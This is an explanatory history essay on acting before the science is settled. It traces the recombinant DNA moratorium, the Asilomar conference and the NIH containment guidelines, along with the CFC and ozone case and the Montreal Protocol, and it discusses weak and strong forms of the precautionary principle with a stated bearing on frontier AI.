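# Precaution before the science was settled: Asilomar, the Montreal Protocol and frontier AI

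## What it means to restrict something before the science is settled

A precautionary restriction limits an activity while the existence, cause or size of its harm is still in doubt. Molecular biologists placed one on their own work in 1974. They had recently learned to make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, usually then copying the result inside a bacterium. Some worried that bacteria with harmful genes might escape from the laboratory and spread. In April the biochemist Paul Berg met a handful of colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and in July the group published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the experiments it considered most dangerous. Time's *Doomsday* listed these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. None of them had harmed anyone.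 According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first moratorium (an agreed temporary halt to a defined activity) in the history of science, and scientists universally observed it. An international conference at Asilomar, in California, took up the question in February 1975, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules in 1976.

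The other case began the same summer, in June 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, could destroy ozone in the stratosphere, which shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs are long-lived chemicals that were used in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. Eleven years later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that ozone was disappearing over Antarctica in the southern spring. Nobody had expected this or could confidently explain it. In September 1987, before scientists had settled on an explanation, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFCs and the related halons used in fire extinguishers. In *How the Montreal Protocol Applied the Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, a history for an advocacy institute, Liam Morris says the matter was settled in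 late 1988.

Governments usually wait for proof of harm before they act, and often for a good while after it. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Noah Sachs, 2011) cites a European Environment Agency study of officials who failed to act on asbestos, tobacco, the synthetic hormone DES and mad cow disease until long after the risks were common knowledge. The reasons people acted earlier at Asilomar and in the Montreal Protocol bear on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, because the worst harms that people fear from it have not happened, and much of the argument over restricting it is about how much proof to require.

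### Knowledge gaps and adoption failures

People may fail to prevent a harm because of a knowledge gap, where nobody yet knows of the hazard or how to prevent it, or an adoption failure, where people know of a workable precaution but do not take it.

Gérard Mégie (2006), in *From Stratospheric Ozone to Climate Change*, points out that chemists first made CFCs in the 1930s, but atmospheric scientists did not fully work out the natural balance of ozone until the end of the 1960s. A manufacturer in 1950 had no reason to think about the stratosphere. After 1974, manufacturers no longer had that excuse. Mégie calculates that if governments had halved world production in 1978, from 800,000 tons a year to 400,000, and halved it again once measurements showed global ozone loss in the 1980s, chlorine in the stratosphere would have levelled off in the early 1990s, just under the concentration at which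 large ozone losses first appeared near the poles. This programme would have cost about 13 per cent more than the actual one, at a 5 per cent discount rate.

That calculation relies on hindsight, because it assumes that the stratosphere can absorb 200,000 tons a year, a figure from computer models that didn't exist in 1978. But nobody needed a model to see that making less CFC would put less of it into the air, so the delay after 1974 looks at least partly like an adoption failure.

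Asilomar and the Montreal Protocol show that institutions can adopt a restriction while the hazard is still in doubt. Even one such case refutes the generalization, suggested by cases like asbestos, that institutions always adopt safety measures after the knowledge is in. Adoption may still usually come after knowledge, and two celebrated successes are too few to show how often institutions act earlier. The order also depends on which knowledge is meant, since a person can know a good deal about one aspect of a danger and nothing about another.

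### Four things that can be unsettled

People who call the science unsettled may be unsure whether a harmful mechanism exists, whether anyone has observed the harm, how large the harm will be, or whether anyone knows a remedy.

The mechanism of harm is often uncertain for poisons at low doses. Where it lacks data, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assumes that harm shrinks in proportion to the dose and that no dose is completely safe. Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, cites evidence that many agents harmful at high doses do some good at low ones. If so, the mechanism the EPA guards against is absent at the low doses it regulates. The biologists of 1974 were in a similar position. They had a conjecture about what a bacterium with genes from another organism might do, but had not shown that it would.

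Scientists may propose a mechanism for damage years before anyone sees it happen. They did so for CFCs in 1974, and the damage was not seen until 1985. Waiting to see it would have made it worse, because it appears long after the emissions that cause it. CFCs may stay in a refrigerator or foam panel for years before they leak, and then take another three to five years on average to reach the stratosphere. Mégie estimates that the first trends scientists measured in the mid-1980s reflected only what industry had emitted before 1970, less than a quarter of the total up to then. Governments could therefore no longer prevent much of the damage. The Antarctic hole presented the opposite difficulty, because scientists could see the ozone loss but disagreed about its cause.

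The size of a harm can remain uncertain even when its mechanism and the damage it does are clear. Sunstein's example is arsenic in American drinking water. Tightening the limit from fifty parts per billion to ten would have cost over 200 million dollars a year, and the available estimates suggested it might save as few as five lives a year or more than a hundred.

Knowledge of the remedy is separate from all of this. Suppose the milk smells faintly sour. Whoever pours it away does not know whether it would have made anyone ill, and does not need to know, because pouring it away works in either case and costs a carton of milk. Here the remedy is certain and the hazard is not. The reverse also happens. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands, an example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*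 sets out with numbers. Adding iron acetate might save the lake. It would certainly do some harm to animals that drink there, which Hansson scores at −5, against −12 for the death of the lake. Scientists hold three opinions about what the treatment would do, and how well each choice turns out depends on which opinion is right:

| | Only treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
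|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

A cautious person might choose the option whose worst outcome is less bad. Someone following this rule, which decision theorists call maximin, would do nothing, since −12 is better than −17. Another cautious person might work out how far each option could fall short of the best choice in the same circumstances, then choose the option with the smaller maximum shortfall. Someone following this rule, called minimax regret, would add the iron acetate, because treatment can fall short by at most 5 and doing nothing by as much as 7. Both rules have defenders as interpretations of precaution, so when the remedy is in doubt, deciding to be careful is not enough to settle what to do.

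In 1974 the biologists could know that halting an experiment would prevent its harm without knowing how dangerous it was, because an experiment that nobody performs cannot release a dangerous organism. The remedy for CFCs was a little less secure. Making less of them would certainly limit whatever damage they did, but it would not have closed the Antarctic hole if some natural change in the polar air had opened it. In both cases people acted before they understood the hazard, but they already knew something about what the remedy would do. The claim that adoption trails knowledge may therefore still hold if it is limited to knowledge of the remedy.

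### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

Lawyers and philosophers discuss acting before there is proof as the precautionary principle. The idea goes back at least to German environmental policy of the 1970s, and Sunstein reports versions of it in at least fourteen international documents. These versions differ greatly in what they require.

The weak form of the precautionary principle holds only that uncertainty is no reason to delay. The standard wording is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration*, which 172 countries adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, five years after the ozone treaty. It states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty ..." for putting off cost-effective measures. The principle therefore applies only when the threat is grave and the measure is worth its cost.

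Sunstein accepts the weak form and considers it close to a truism, useful mainly against people who demand certainty before they will spend anything. In a 1998 survey he cites, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that we should take no step with economic costs until we are sure that global warming is really a problem. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, sees a larger role for the weak form. He reads it as a constraint on the choice of decision procedure that rules out any procedure uncertainty can bring to a standstill. American chemicals law provides an example of such a procedure. The courts read a 1976 statute as requiring the EPA to weigh the costs and benefits of a proposed restriction and of a whole range of alternatives, and Sachs reports that under this burden the agency could not get even asbestos, a known carcinogen, off the market.

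The strong form moves the burden of proof from the public to those who want to carry on an activity. A group of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists gave it its best-known wording at the Wingspread conference in 1998. The weak form lets a regulator act on incomplete evidence, but under the strong form a restriction stands until somebody shows that the activity is safe enough.

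Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. He reads it as requiring regulation wherever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. But regulation creates possible risks too. Long testing of a new drug protects some patients from side effects but keeps the drug from others it would have helped. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. A strict arsenic limit could make public water so expensive that people dig private wells, where the arsenic is worse. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to offer guidance only because people focus on one danger and overlook the others.

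Sachs replies that hardly anyone defends the principle in that form. His own version applies only to serious threats. It sets up a presumption in favour of regulation, which the proponent can overcome by showing that the risk is acceptable, though not necessarily zero. Some American law has long worked this way. All fifty states forbid people to practise medicine until they prove their competence. The rule leads to some deaths as well as saving lives, because it limits the supply of doctors and some 65 million Americans live in areas short of health workers, yet every state legislature has been able to choose. Drug approval works the same way, with faster tracks for urgent medicines to reduce the delay that Sunstein criticises.

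These examples show that the burden of proof can rest on the activity without paralysing anybody, but not that the choice to put it there came from the principle. Legislators judged that untrained surgeons were a worse danger than too few surgeons, and they could not have learned that from the principle's wording. Sachs more or less grants this when he leaves the standard of proof to legislation. He would keep the strong form for serious threats that milder means, such as liability in the courts, cannot handle.

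Limiting the principle to serious threats is also not enough because, as Steel observes, the contradiction returns whenever the precaution's side effects are serious too. He proposes a consistency requirement under which the version of the principle used to justify a restriction must not also count against that restriction. Among the restrictions that meet this requirement, one should prefer the cheapest. This seems the better answer to Sunstein, since it requires anyone proposing a restriction to examine it in the same way as the activity it would restrict.

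### What they knew and what they gave up

Whether a restriction was precautionary depends on what the decision-makers knew when they imposed it and what they gave up.

The date of a restriction matters because later discoveries distort how we judge it. In the early 1970s scientists suspected that exhaust from supersonic aircraft would thin the ozone layer, a threat that Mégie says turned out to be unfounded. A government that had grounded the aircraft and one that had banned CFCs in 1974 would both have acted on a suspicion, but only the suspicion about CFCs proved right. Because that difference emerged afterwards, it cannot make one decision more responsible than the other. Christian Munthe, whose ethics of risk is summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that a decision is responsible if people can defend it on the information they had when they made it, even if it turns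 out badly.

Morris describes precaution as forgoing the tangible benefits of an activity to avoid consequences that may be irreversible. If people gave up little by accepting a restriction, it is poor evidence that they were willing to sacrifice benefits for safety under uncertainty. For example, a chemical firm with a substitute ready to sell can support a ban without believing the science.

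## Containment matched to estimated risk in the recombinant DNA rules of 1974 to 1976

In 1974, molecular biologists could describe step by step the accident they feared, but nobody had seen it happen. Over the next two years, they and NIH replaced the moratorium with rules that let most experiments go ahead under safeguards. The rules required stricter safeguards for experiments that seemed more dangerous, although nobody had measured any of the dangers.

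### Copying a gene in a gut bacterium

A bacterium keeps most of its genes on a chromosome, but it may also carry plasmids, small separate loops of DNA that copy themselves. To make recombinant DNA, a biologist extracts plasmids from bacteria and cuts them open with a restriction enzyme, a protein bacteria use to defend themselves against foreign DNA. The biologist cuts DNA from another organism, such as a fly, a frog or a human, with the same enzyme and mixes the two in a test tube. The most convenient restriction enzymes leave "sticky" ends, short loose strands that pair with any other end cut by the same enzyme. Some of the foreign pieces therefore attach to opened plasmids and close the loop, and another enzyme seals the joins.

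The biologist then puts the loops into living bacteria. Whenever a bacterium divides, it copies the loop along with its own DNA, so one cell soon produces a large population, or clone, in which every member carries the foreign gene. Biologists call the plasmid a vector and the bacterium its host. A phage, a virus that infects bacteria, can also serve as the vector. Talbot explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the foreign piece is usually one gene or less, in a cell that has thousands of its own, so the result is not half bacterium and half frog.

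Some experiments insert a known gene. In a shotgun experiment, the biologist instead cuts up all of an organism's DNA, lets plasmids pick up fragments at random, and searches the resulting clones for an interesting one. This may copy unidentified genes, some of which could be harmful.

The usual host was K-12, a laboratory strain of *Escherichia coli* descended from bacteria cultured from a Stanford Hospital patient in the 1920s. It grew easily, biologists knew it well, and it seemed harmless. But other strains of *E. coli* live in the human intestine, and *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) traces much of the alarm to the possibility that an altered K-12 would come into contact with them there.

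The accident would begin when a laboratory worker swallowed *E. coli* K-12 carrying a dangerous gene. K-12 does not usually settle in a normal bowel, but Singer (1977) notes in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* that it survives passage through it, so a plasmid might move from K-12 into the bacteria that live there permanently. If the plasmid carried a toxin gene, those bacteria might make the toxin. If it carried DNA from a tumour virus, the DNA might get into human cells and help cause cancer. The resident bacteria could then spread the gene from one person to the next.

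NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) reviews what biologists knew about these steps. Genes from one species of bacterium seemed to work in another, so a bacterial toxin gene might well work in E. coli. There was hardly any evidence that animal genes worked in bacteria. NIH also expected most altered bacteria to die out, because unneeded genes would slow their growth. It calculated that if they began as 90 per cent of a population and grew 10 per cent more slowly than their natural rivals, they would fall to one in a million in 207 generations, or less than nine days at one generation an hour. Antibiotic resistance was an exception, since a resistance gene helps bacteria survive wherever people use the drug. NIH knew of no case in which the technique had produced a hazardous organism.

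### From one experiment to a moratorium

The dispute began with an experiment Paul Berg was planning at Stanford University in 1971. Berg studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and wanted to know whether it could carry foreign genes into animal cells as phages carry them into bacteria. His group prepared to join SV40 DNA to bacterial genes held in a phage. His graduate student Janet Mertz also wanted to know whether bacteria would copy the SV40 DNA. In June she described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and a microbiologist there, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who later issued the 1976 rules, writes that Pollack reminded Berg that SV40 makes human cells in culture look like tumour cells, and that the experiment would put it in "a bug that grows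 in your gut".

SV40 had already reached several million people through contaminated early polio vaccine, and doctors had seen no change in their cancer rates. This gave some reassurance about the virus, but less about a gut bacterium that would go on copying the virus's genes. Berg consulted other scientists, and in the autumn he put off the part of the experiment that involved E. coli.

Many of the scientists taking up the technique had trained as biochemists and had little experience of dangerous microbes. Norton Zinder, a microbiologist at Rockefeller University, recalled in an interview quoted by Peterson that they did not know the usual procedures for protecting the investigator from infection, let alone the public. Warnings tended to come from virus researchers. Andrew Lewis at NIH had hybrids of SV40 and an adenovirus, a kind of virus that causes respiratory infections, and was reluctant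 to send samples to anyone who would not acknowledge the possible hazard and agree to take precautions. In January 1973 Berg and others brought about 100 scientists to Asilomar for a first meeting, on the hazards of tumour viruses. The participants found no evidence that any known laboratory virus had caused cancer in people, and Lewis came away less worried about that danger.

Meanwhile, gene splicing became much easier. In 1972 Mertz and others found that the restriction enzyme EcoRI leaves sticky ends when it cuts DNA. Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanley Cohen, of Stanford, soon used it to join two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics, and put the combination into E. coli. Boyer described the work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal meeting in New Hampshire. Someone in the audience called out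 that researchers could now combine any DNA.

Two participants asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time for a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning, after about half an hour of discussion, the participants voted to send the National Academy of Sciences a letter asking it to look into the problem. They also voted to publish the letter, which appeared in *Science* in September. It warned that new plasmids and viruses might have "biological activity of unpredictable nature" and also mentioned the good the research could do.

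The Academy put Berg in charge, which led to the meeting of April 1974 and the letter of that July. At the meeting Zinder remarked, as Berg remembered it, that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. The letter's eleven signatories, who included Boyer and Cohen, divided the experiments they wanted everyone to defer into two types:

- **Type I:** making new self-copying plasmids that could give bacteria resistance to an antibiotic, or the ability to form a toxin, where the strain did not already have it.
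- **Type II:** joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses.

The signatories asked only that colleagues think carefully before starting experiments that joined animal DNA to plasmids or phages. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

The 1974 letter "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" proposed that scientists defer certain experiments until the hazards had been better evaluated or there were adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Adequate containment would therefore be enough for the work to resume, even if the hazards were no better understood.

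Some biologists wanted to go further than the letter. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama promised in a sixteen-page reply to stop his own Type I experiments, and argued for tighter restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection, took offence at the letter, partly because the version in *Nature* was missing a word, which made it look as if the signatories had banned his long-standing research.

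### The Asilomar conference

The international meeting opened at Asilomar on 24 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, with 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. The organisers limited attendance and invited people who were doing or contemplating the research, experts who could help assess its hazards, and others the session chairs selected.

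Three working groups had prepared proposals. The group on plasmids and phages offered an elaborate classification of experiments. Anderson asked for a show of hands from its members who had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and the members had to admit they had too little. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the moratorium without the kind of categories the group wanted. Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months.

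A group on animal viruses thought most of the work in its field could go ahead under the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for tumour viruses of moderate risk. Lewis, a member of the group, dissented in a one-page minority report. He wanted to allow the experiments only once there were vectors that were safe at least in theory. A day later the group put out a new version, signed by eight members, which asked for both laboratory barriers and weakened organisms in experiments that put viral or animal DNA into bacteria.

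The third group dealt with DNA from animals, plants and other complex organisms. It could imagine a foreign gene making a bacterium produce a toxin or helping it spread or cause disease, or the DNA itself infecting a plant or animal. The group had no data to choose among these possibilities, and some of the experiments it wanted to restrict could have supplied them. It put all shotgun experiments with complex organisms in its highest hazard class.

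The conference got past this difficulty mainly through biological containment, the use of hosts and vectors that cannot survive outside the laboratory. The idea was not entirely new, but Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, led a session on it and persuaded many participants that it could allow blocked research to go ahead. A group of phage specialists worked late that night and had designed a safer vector by morning. Biologists knew how to breed bacteria that needed special conditions to live, and could test whether those bacteria survived, even though they could not say how likely an altered bacterium was to harm anyone.

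On the last morning the organisers presented a statement they had spent the night writing. Brenner asked for a vote on whether the work should proceed with appropriate safeguards, and an overwhelming majority agreed that it should. Much of the detail was more contentious, but when Berg called for a vote on the whole statement, only four or five people raised their hands against it. Fredrickson identifies Watson, Cohen, Joshua Lederberg, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky as opponents. Lederberg had warned that the proposals might harden into legislation, and Cohen would not support a text whose wording he had not seen. Others thought the conference was going too fast. Science for the People, an activist group that included bacterial geneticists, had sent an open letter asking scientists to continue the moratorium until the public had more say.

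After the vote, the organisers rewrote the statement to take account of the discussion, the votes and written comments, so the published text differs from the one participants voted on. They also dropped a section that the participants had not discussed. In its place, Berg and colleagues sent the Academy a separate outline of possible ways to monitor compliance.

### What the Summary Statement admitted and required

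*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) openly acknowledges how little its signatories knew. They had little information about how long laboratory bacteria and phages survive outside the laboratory, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. They knew nothing about whether bacteria or phages carrying DNA from complex organisms could infect higher organisms. They also pointed out that molecular biologists did not usually do the ecological research that could answer these questions, so someone would have to arrange for them to work with people who did.

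They concluded that this ignorance called for considerable caution, but that most of the work should continue. They recommended that scientists build containment into the design of every experiment and match its effectiveness as closely as possible to the estimated risk. The estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so standards should start high and change as knowledge and containment methods improved. The signatories acknowledged that many of the hazards might prove smaller than they suspected.

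Matching containment to risk needs a scale for each. The statement used the same four names for both:

| Tier | Kind of experiment | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that biologists can assess accurately and expect to be minimal, such as joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations that seem unlikely to change the host's ecology or its power to cause disease very much, such as most work with DNA from cold-blooded animals | No pipetting by mouth, limited access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
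| Moderate | A real chance of an organism that could cause disease or disrupt its surroundings, such as work with tumour-virus DNA or random DNA from mammals | Gloves, air pressure lower than outside, hosts and vectors that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Potentially severe disease or ecological disruption | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened hosts |

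Some experiments remained off limits under any available containment. Berg and colleagues asked scientists to defer cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or DNA containing toxin genes, and not to grow more than ten litres of any culture whose recombinant DNA could make a harmful product.

The statement kept the 1974 letter's ban on toxin genes but allowed experiments with tumour viruses under certain conditions. Anyone cloning a whole tumour virus in bacteria had to use a host and vector shown to be unable to thrive outside the laboratory. Biologists were still building these in February 1975, though the signatories expected them "in the near future". Until they were ready, the moratorium on such experiments in effect continued.

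### The NIH grades of containment

The NIH advisory committee that Berg's group had requested met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules, then spent most of the year writing its own. When it circulated a draft in the summer, many scientists wrote to criticise it, most of them because they found it too lax. In December the committee met at La Jolla, California, and voted item by item on three versions laid out line by line. According to the guidelines that NIH reprinted, hazards could for the present only be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon".

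Fredrickson issued the final guidelines on 23 June 1976. American environmental law assumes that an agency will study the effects of a major action before taking it, but he did not wait for the study because dangerous organisms were more likely to escape while NIH had no rules in force. NIH (1976) described the guidelines as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. They also added a test to be applied before containment was considered: researchers should use recombinant DNA only for knowledge or benefits they could not readily get by conventional methods.

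NIH set four grades of physical containment. P1 was an ordinary microbiology laboratory with good working habits, like the ones hospitals use to grow bacteria from their patients. P2 added equipment such as safety cabinets for certain operations. In a P3 laboratory, air flowed inwards, and Talbot compares the whole room to a giant fume hood. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets, with further barriers around them.

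NIH graded biological containment separately, from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant ordinary K-12 with a plasmid that could not transfer itself to other bacteria, or with a suitable phage. For EK2, researchers had to modify the host, the vector or both, for example by making the bacterium sensitive to bile or dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. They then had to show in laboratory tests that no more than about one in 100 million copies of a marker gene on the vector survived outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 required the same performance in tests on animals, including humans or other primates, and in other relevant environments. The NIH director had to certify every EK2 and EK3 combination of host and vector.

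The guidelines assumed that an ordinary laboratory accident might involve a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. If a worker swallowed 1,000 bacteria that met the EK2 standard, and the laboratory survival rate held in the body, the chance that even one copy of the gene would survive would be about one in 100,000. Ten litres of dense culture, at a billion bacteria per millilitre, contain ten trillion, of which about 100,000 could survive if all of it escaped. The same survival rate is therefore much less reassuring in a factory than at a laboratory bench, which is presumably one reason the guidelines limited the volume when the product was harmful.

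Singer explains that the committee always prescribed both kinds of containment, so that each could make up for a failure in the other. To some extent they were also interchangeable. The rules gave researchers a practical reason to learn more about the DNA they were using. Random bird DNA required P3 with EK2, but a researcher who purified a piece of it to 99 per cent and showed that it had no harmful genes could use either P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Researchers who characterised a clone thoroughly and found it harmless could ask NIH for permission to use even lighter containment.

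The committee thought P4 and a weakened host might well contain even the most dangerous experiments, but that the consequences of a failure would be too serious. NIH therefore banned, for the time being, cloning DNA from organisms such as the smallpox, Lassa and yellow fever viruses, or from tumour viruses that the National Cancer Institute rated a moderate risk. It also banned cloning genes for potent poisons, including botulinum toxin and snake venom. Nobody could deliberately release an altered organism into the environment, make a plant disease more virulent or able to attack more species, or give microbes a drug resistance they were not known to acquire naturally if this might make a useful treatment less effective. The ten-litre limit stayed, although the committee could grant exceptions for work of direct benefit to society.

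### Monkey DNA and frog DNA

In January 1977, an NIH grantee who wanted to clone random pieces of DNA from an adult frog needed a P2 laboratory and an EK2 host. Doing the same with DNA from an adult monkey required either a P3 laboratory with an EK3 host or a P4 laboratory with an EK2 host.

| Source of random DNA | Adult tissue | Embryonic or germ-line tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 | P3 with EK2 |
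| Other mammals and birds | P3 with EK2 | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 | P2 with EK1 |

By that month NIH had certified EK2 combinations based on a weakened strain called χ1776 and on a modified phage, but nobody had submitted an EK3 system. The monkey experiment could therefore take place only in one of the few P4 laboratories. The frog experiment needed safety cabinets and one of the certified combinations.

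Nobody had shown that cloned monkey DNA was dangerous or that cloned frog DNA was safe, so the committee reasoned from what the fragments might contain. An animal's tissues may harbour viruses, and some viruses insert their DNA into the animal's own. A monkey virus seemed more likely than a frog virus to infect people, so a random piece of monkey DNA was more likely to include something that could cause human disease. Berg and colleagues had already given this reason in 1975 for treating DNA from warm-blooded animals more strictly. Singer adds that primate genes might function in people, with harmful effects.

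NIH also noted that primates share more stretches of DNA sequence with humans than mice, fish or plants do, and two pieces of DNA are more likely to recombine if they have such stretches in common. If cloned DNA reached a human cell, a monkey fragment was therefore more likely than a frog fragment to insert into the cell's own DNA.

The committee required less containment for embryonic tissue from either animal because an embryo has had less opportunity than an adult to pick up viral infections. It raised the requirement to P3 with EK2 for DNA from cold-blooded vertebrates that produce a potent toxin, because it knew of a particular gene in these animals that it did not want in E. coli.

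These arguments give good grounds for ranking monkey DNA as riskier than frog DNA, but much weaker grounds for how far apart to place them. The committee could rank the two risks by knowing only that one experiment had more ways to go wrong, or likelier ones. To decide that monkey DNA needed a P4 laboratory and frog DNA only P2, it would ideally have known roughly how large each risk was, and it did not. If the chance of cloning a dangerous monkey virus was negligible, P4 was a waste of scarce facilities, and if it was high, even P4 might not have been enough. Fredrickson says that a similar hierarchy, proposed by one of the Asilomar working groups, assigned containment arbitrarily.

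### Enforcement through research grants

NIH could refuse to fund scientists who ignored the guidelines, but it could not prosecute them, because the guidelines were not law. A scientist applying for a grant had to estimate the hazards of the proposed experiments and describe the containment. The university had to set up a biohazards committee, which certified that the laboratory, procedures and staff training were adequate. The NIH panel that judged the application's scientific merit then assessed the hazard itself, and could refer disagreements to the advisory committee. NIH staff were not to award a grant for recombinant DNA work that did not conform to the guidelines.

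Once the work began, the scientist in charge had to report serious accidents and illnesses to NIH and to the university's committee. NIH made nearly all its grants to institutions, so the university was also accountable for what its scientists did. NIH would inspect every P4 laboratory, and others when it thought necessary. Otherwise the system depended heavily on the judgment of the people doing the experiments, who were primarily responsible for choosing the right level of containment.

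This gave NIH influence over many laboratories, since it had about 25,000 grantees and contractors, although most of them did not work with recombinant DNA. The original version of the rules applied only to research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). By January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense, NASA and the Energy Research and Development Administration had said that they would apply the rules to their own grantees. A committee of federal agencies later secured agreement to require compliance across federally funded research.

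Other countries made their own arrangements. Britain issued guidelines that Singer judged broadly similar to NIH's, with somewhat stricter definitions for the lower grades of laboratory and no outright bans. A scientist there might therefore get permission for an experiment that NIH would not fund.

In the United States, the main gap in the rules was private firms. The 1976 guidelines did not mention them, and a company that paid for its own research had no grant to lose. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and the federal committee recommended a law to cover industry, but Talbot reports that none of the bills reached the floor of either chamber. A few states and towns, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the rules compulsory. Before doing so, the Cambridge city council stopped all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology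 for six months. During that time, a board of seven residents, including a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business, heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In most of the country, no law on recombinant DNA prevented a company from doing an experiment that NIH had forbidden to its grantees. NIH added a procedure for voluntary compliance in January 1980, and many companies submitted their work for approval.

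## How the recombinant DNA rules were tested and relaxed

The 1976 rules were based on guesses, which NIH expected to revise as it learned more. Evidence about *E. coli* K-12 began to arrive within a year, and most of it was reassuring. NIH first relaxed the rules substantially at the end of 1978, and by mid-1981 it had exempted most recombinant DNA research from them.

### Testing the steps of the accident

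The feared accident required a bacterium to pick up a dangerous gene, escape, establish itself somewhere and make something harmful. *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, multiplies the probabilities of such steps. If each of four steps has a one in a hundred chance of following the one before, the chance of all four is one in 100 million. The combined probability can't be higher than that of the least likely step, so anyone who shows that one step is nearly impossible does not have to measure the others.

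In June 1977, 45 specialists in infectious disease and microbiology met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether *E. coli* K-12 could become an epidemic strain. They had the experience with disease organisms that the plasmid group at Asilomar had admitted it lacked. They concluded that K-12 does not flourish in the human intestine, and that nobody had shown the permitted kind of plasmid spreading from it to other *E. coli* there. They also reported that K-12 had stayed harmless even after researchers used conventional genetics to give it genes known to help other bacteria cause disease. This was probably the strongest evidence, because those researchers had deliberately done something close to what people feared might happen by accident.

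Talbot describes a consensus that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn K-12 into a cause of disease. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiments, which tested only known disease genes. But infectious disease specialists thought it unlikely that an unknown gene would do what known ones had not, because a microbe needs many features working together to cause illness. Curtiss (1977), who had once wanted tighter restrictions than the 1974 letter proposed, also came to regard K-12 experiments as harmless and called for lighter containment.

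Even a bacterium that cannot cause an epidemic might carry a tumour virus into a person who swallows it. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at NIH tested this with polyoma, a mouse virus that causes tumours in rodents. They joined its DNA to plasmids, put the plasmids into *E. coli* and exposed animals to the bacteria. This was one of the experiments that the 1974 letter had asked scientists to defer. They chose polyoma to represent the worst case. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, it was the most infective tumour virus known for hamsters, and a few molecules of its DNA could cause tumours when injected directly. The bacteria carrying polyoma DNA did not cause any tumours. *Science* published the results in 1979.

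However, some combinations of plasmid and viral DNA did infect animals when the researchers gave them without the bacteria. Joining the viral DNA to a plasmid therefore had not always made it harmless, and the animals' safety seems to have depended on the bacteria keeping the DNA away from their cells. Critics writing in *Nature* that December took the results as evidence of danger. Others wondered whether polyoma was a special case, and at one meeting of the NIH advisory committee someone suggested repeating the test with several more viruses. No experiment could establish how many viruses would be enough, because that depended on how much doubt people would accept.

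Scientists could rule out some fears by calculation. Newspapers had suggested that *E. coli* carrying the human insulin gene might colonise people and upset their hormones. Participants at a workshop in Pasadena in April 1980 assumed that the altered bacteria had replaced all the normal *E. coli* in someone's intestine, about 1 per cent of the bacteria there. They also assumed that 30 per cent of the protein these bacteria made was proinsulin, from which the body makes insulin, and that all of it reached the blood, although the intestine absorbs proteins very poorly. Even then, the person would gain only 0.6 units of insulin a day, on top of the 25 to 30 units the body normally makes. Similar calculations for several other hormones gave changes of less than 10 per cent. The result for interferon, a protein that doctors were trying against cancer, was less reassuring. The bacteria might release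 about 70 micrograms, roughly the largest daily dose then in use, and nobody knew the long-term effects.

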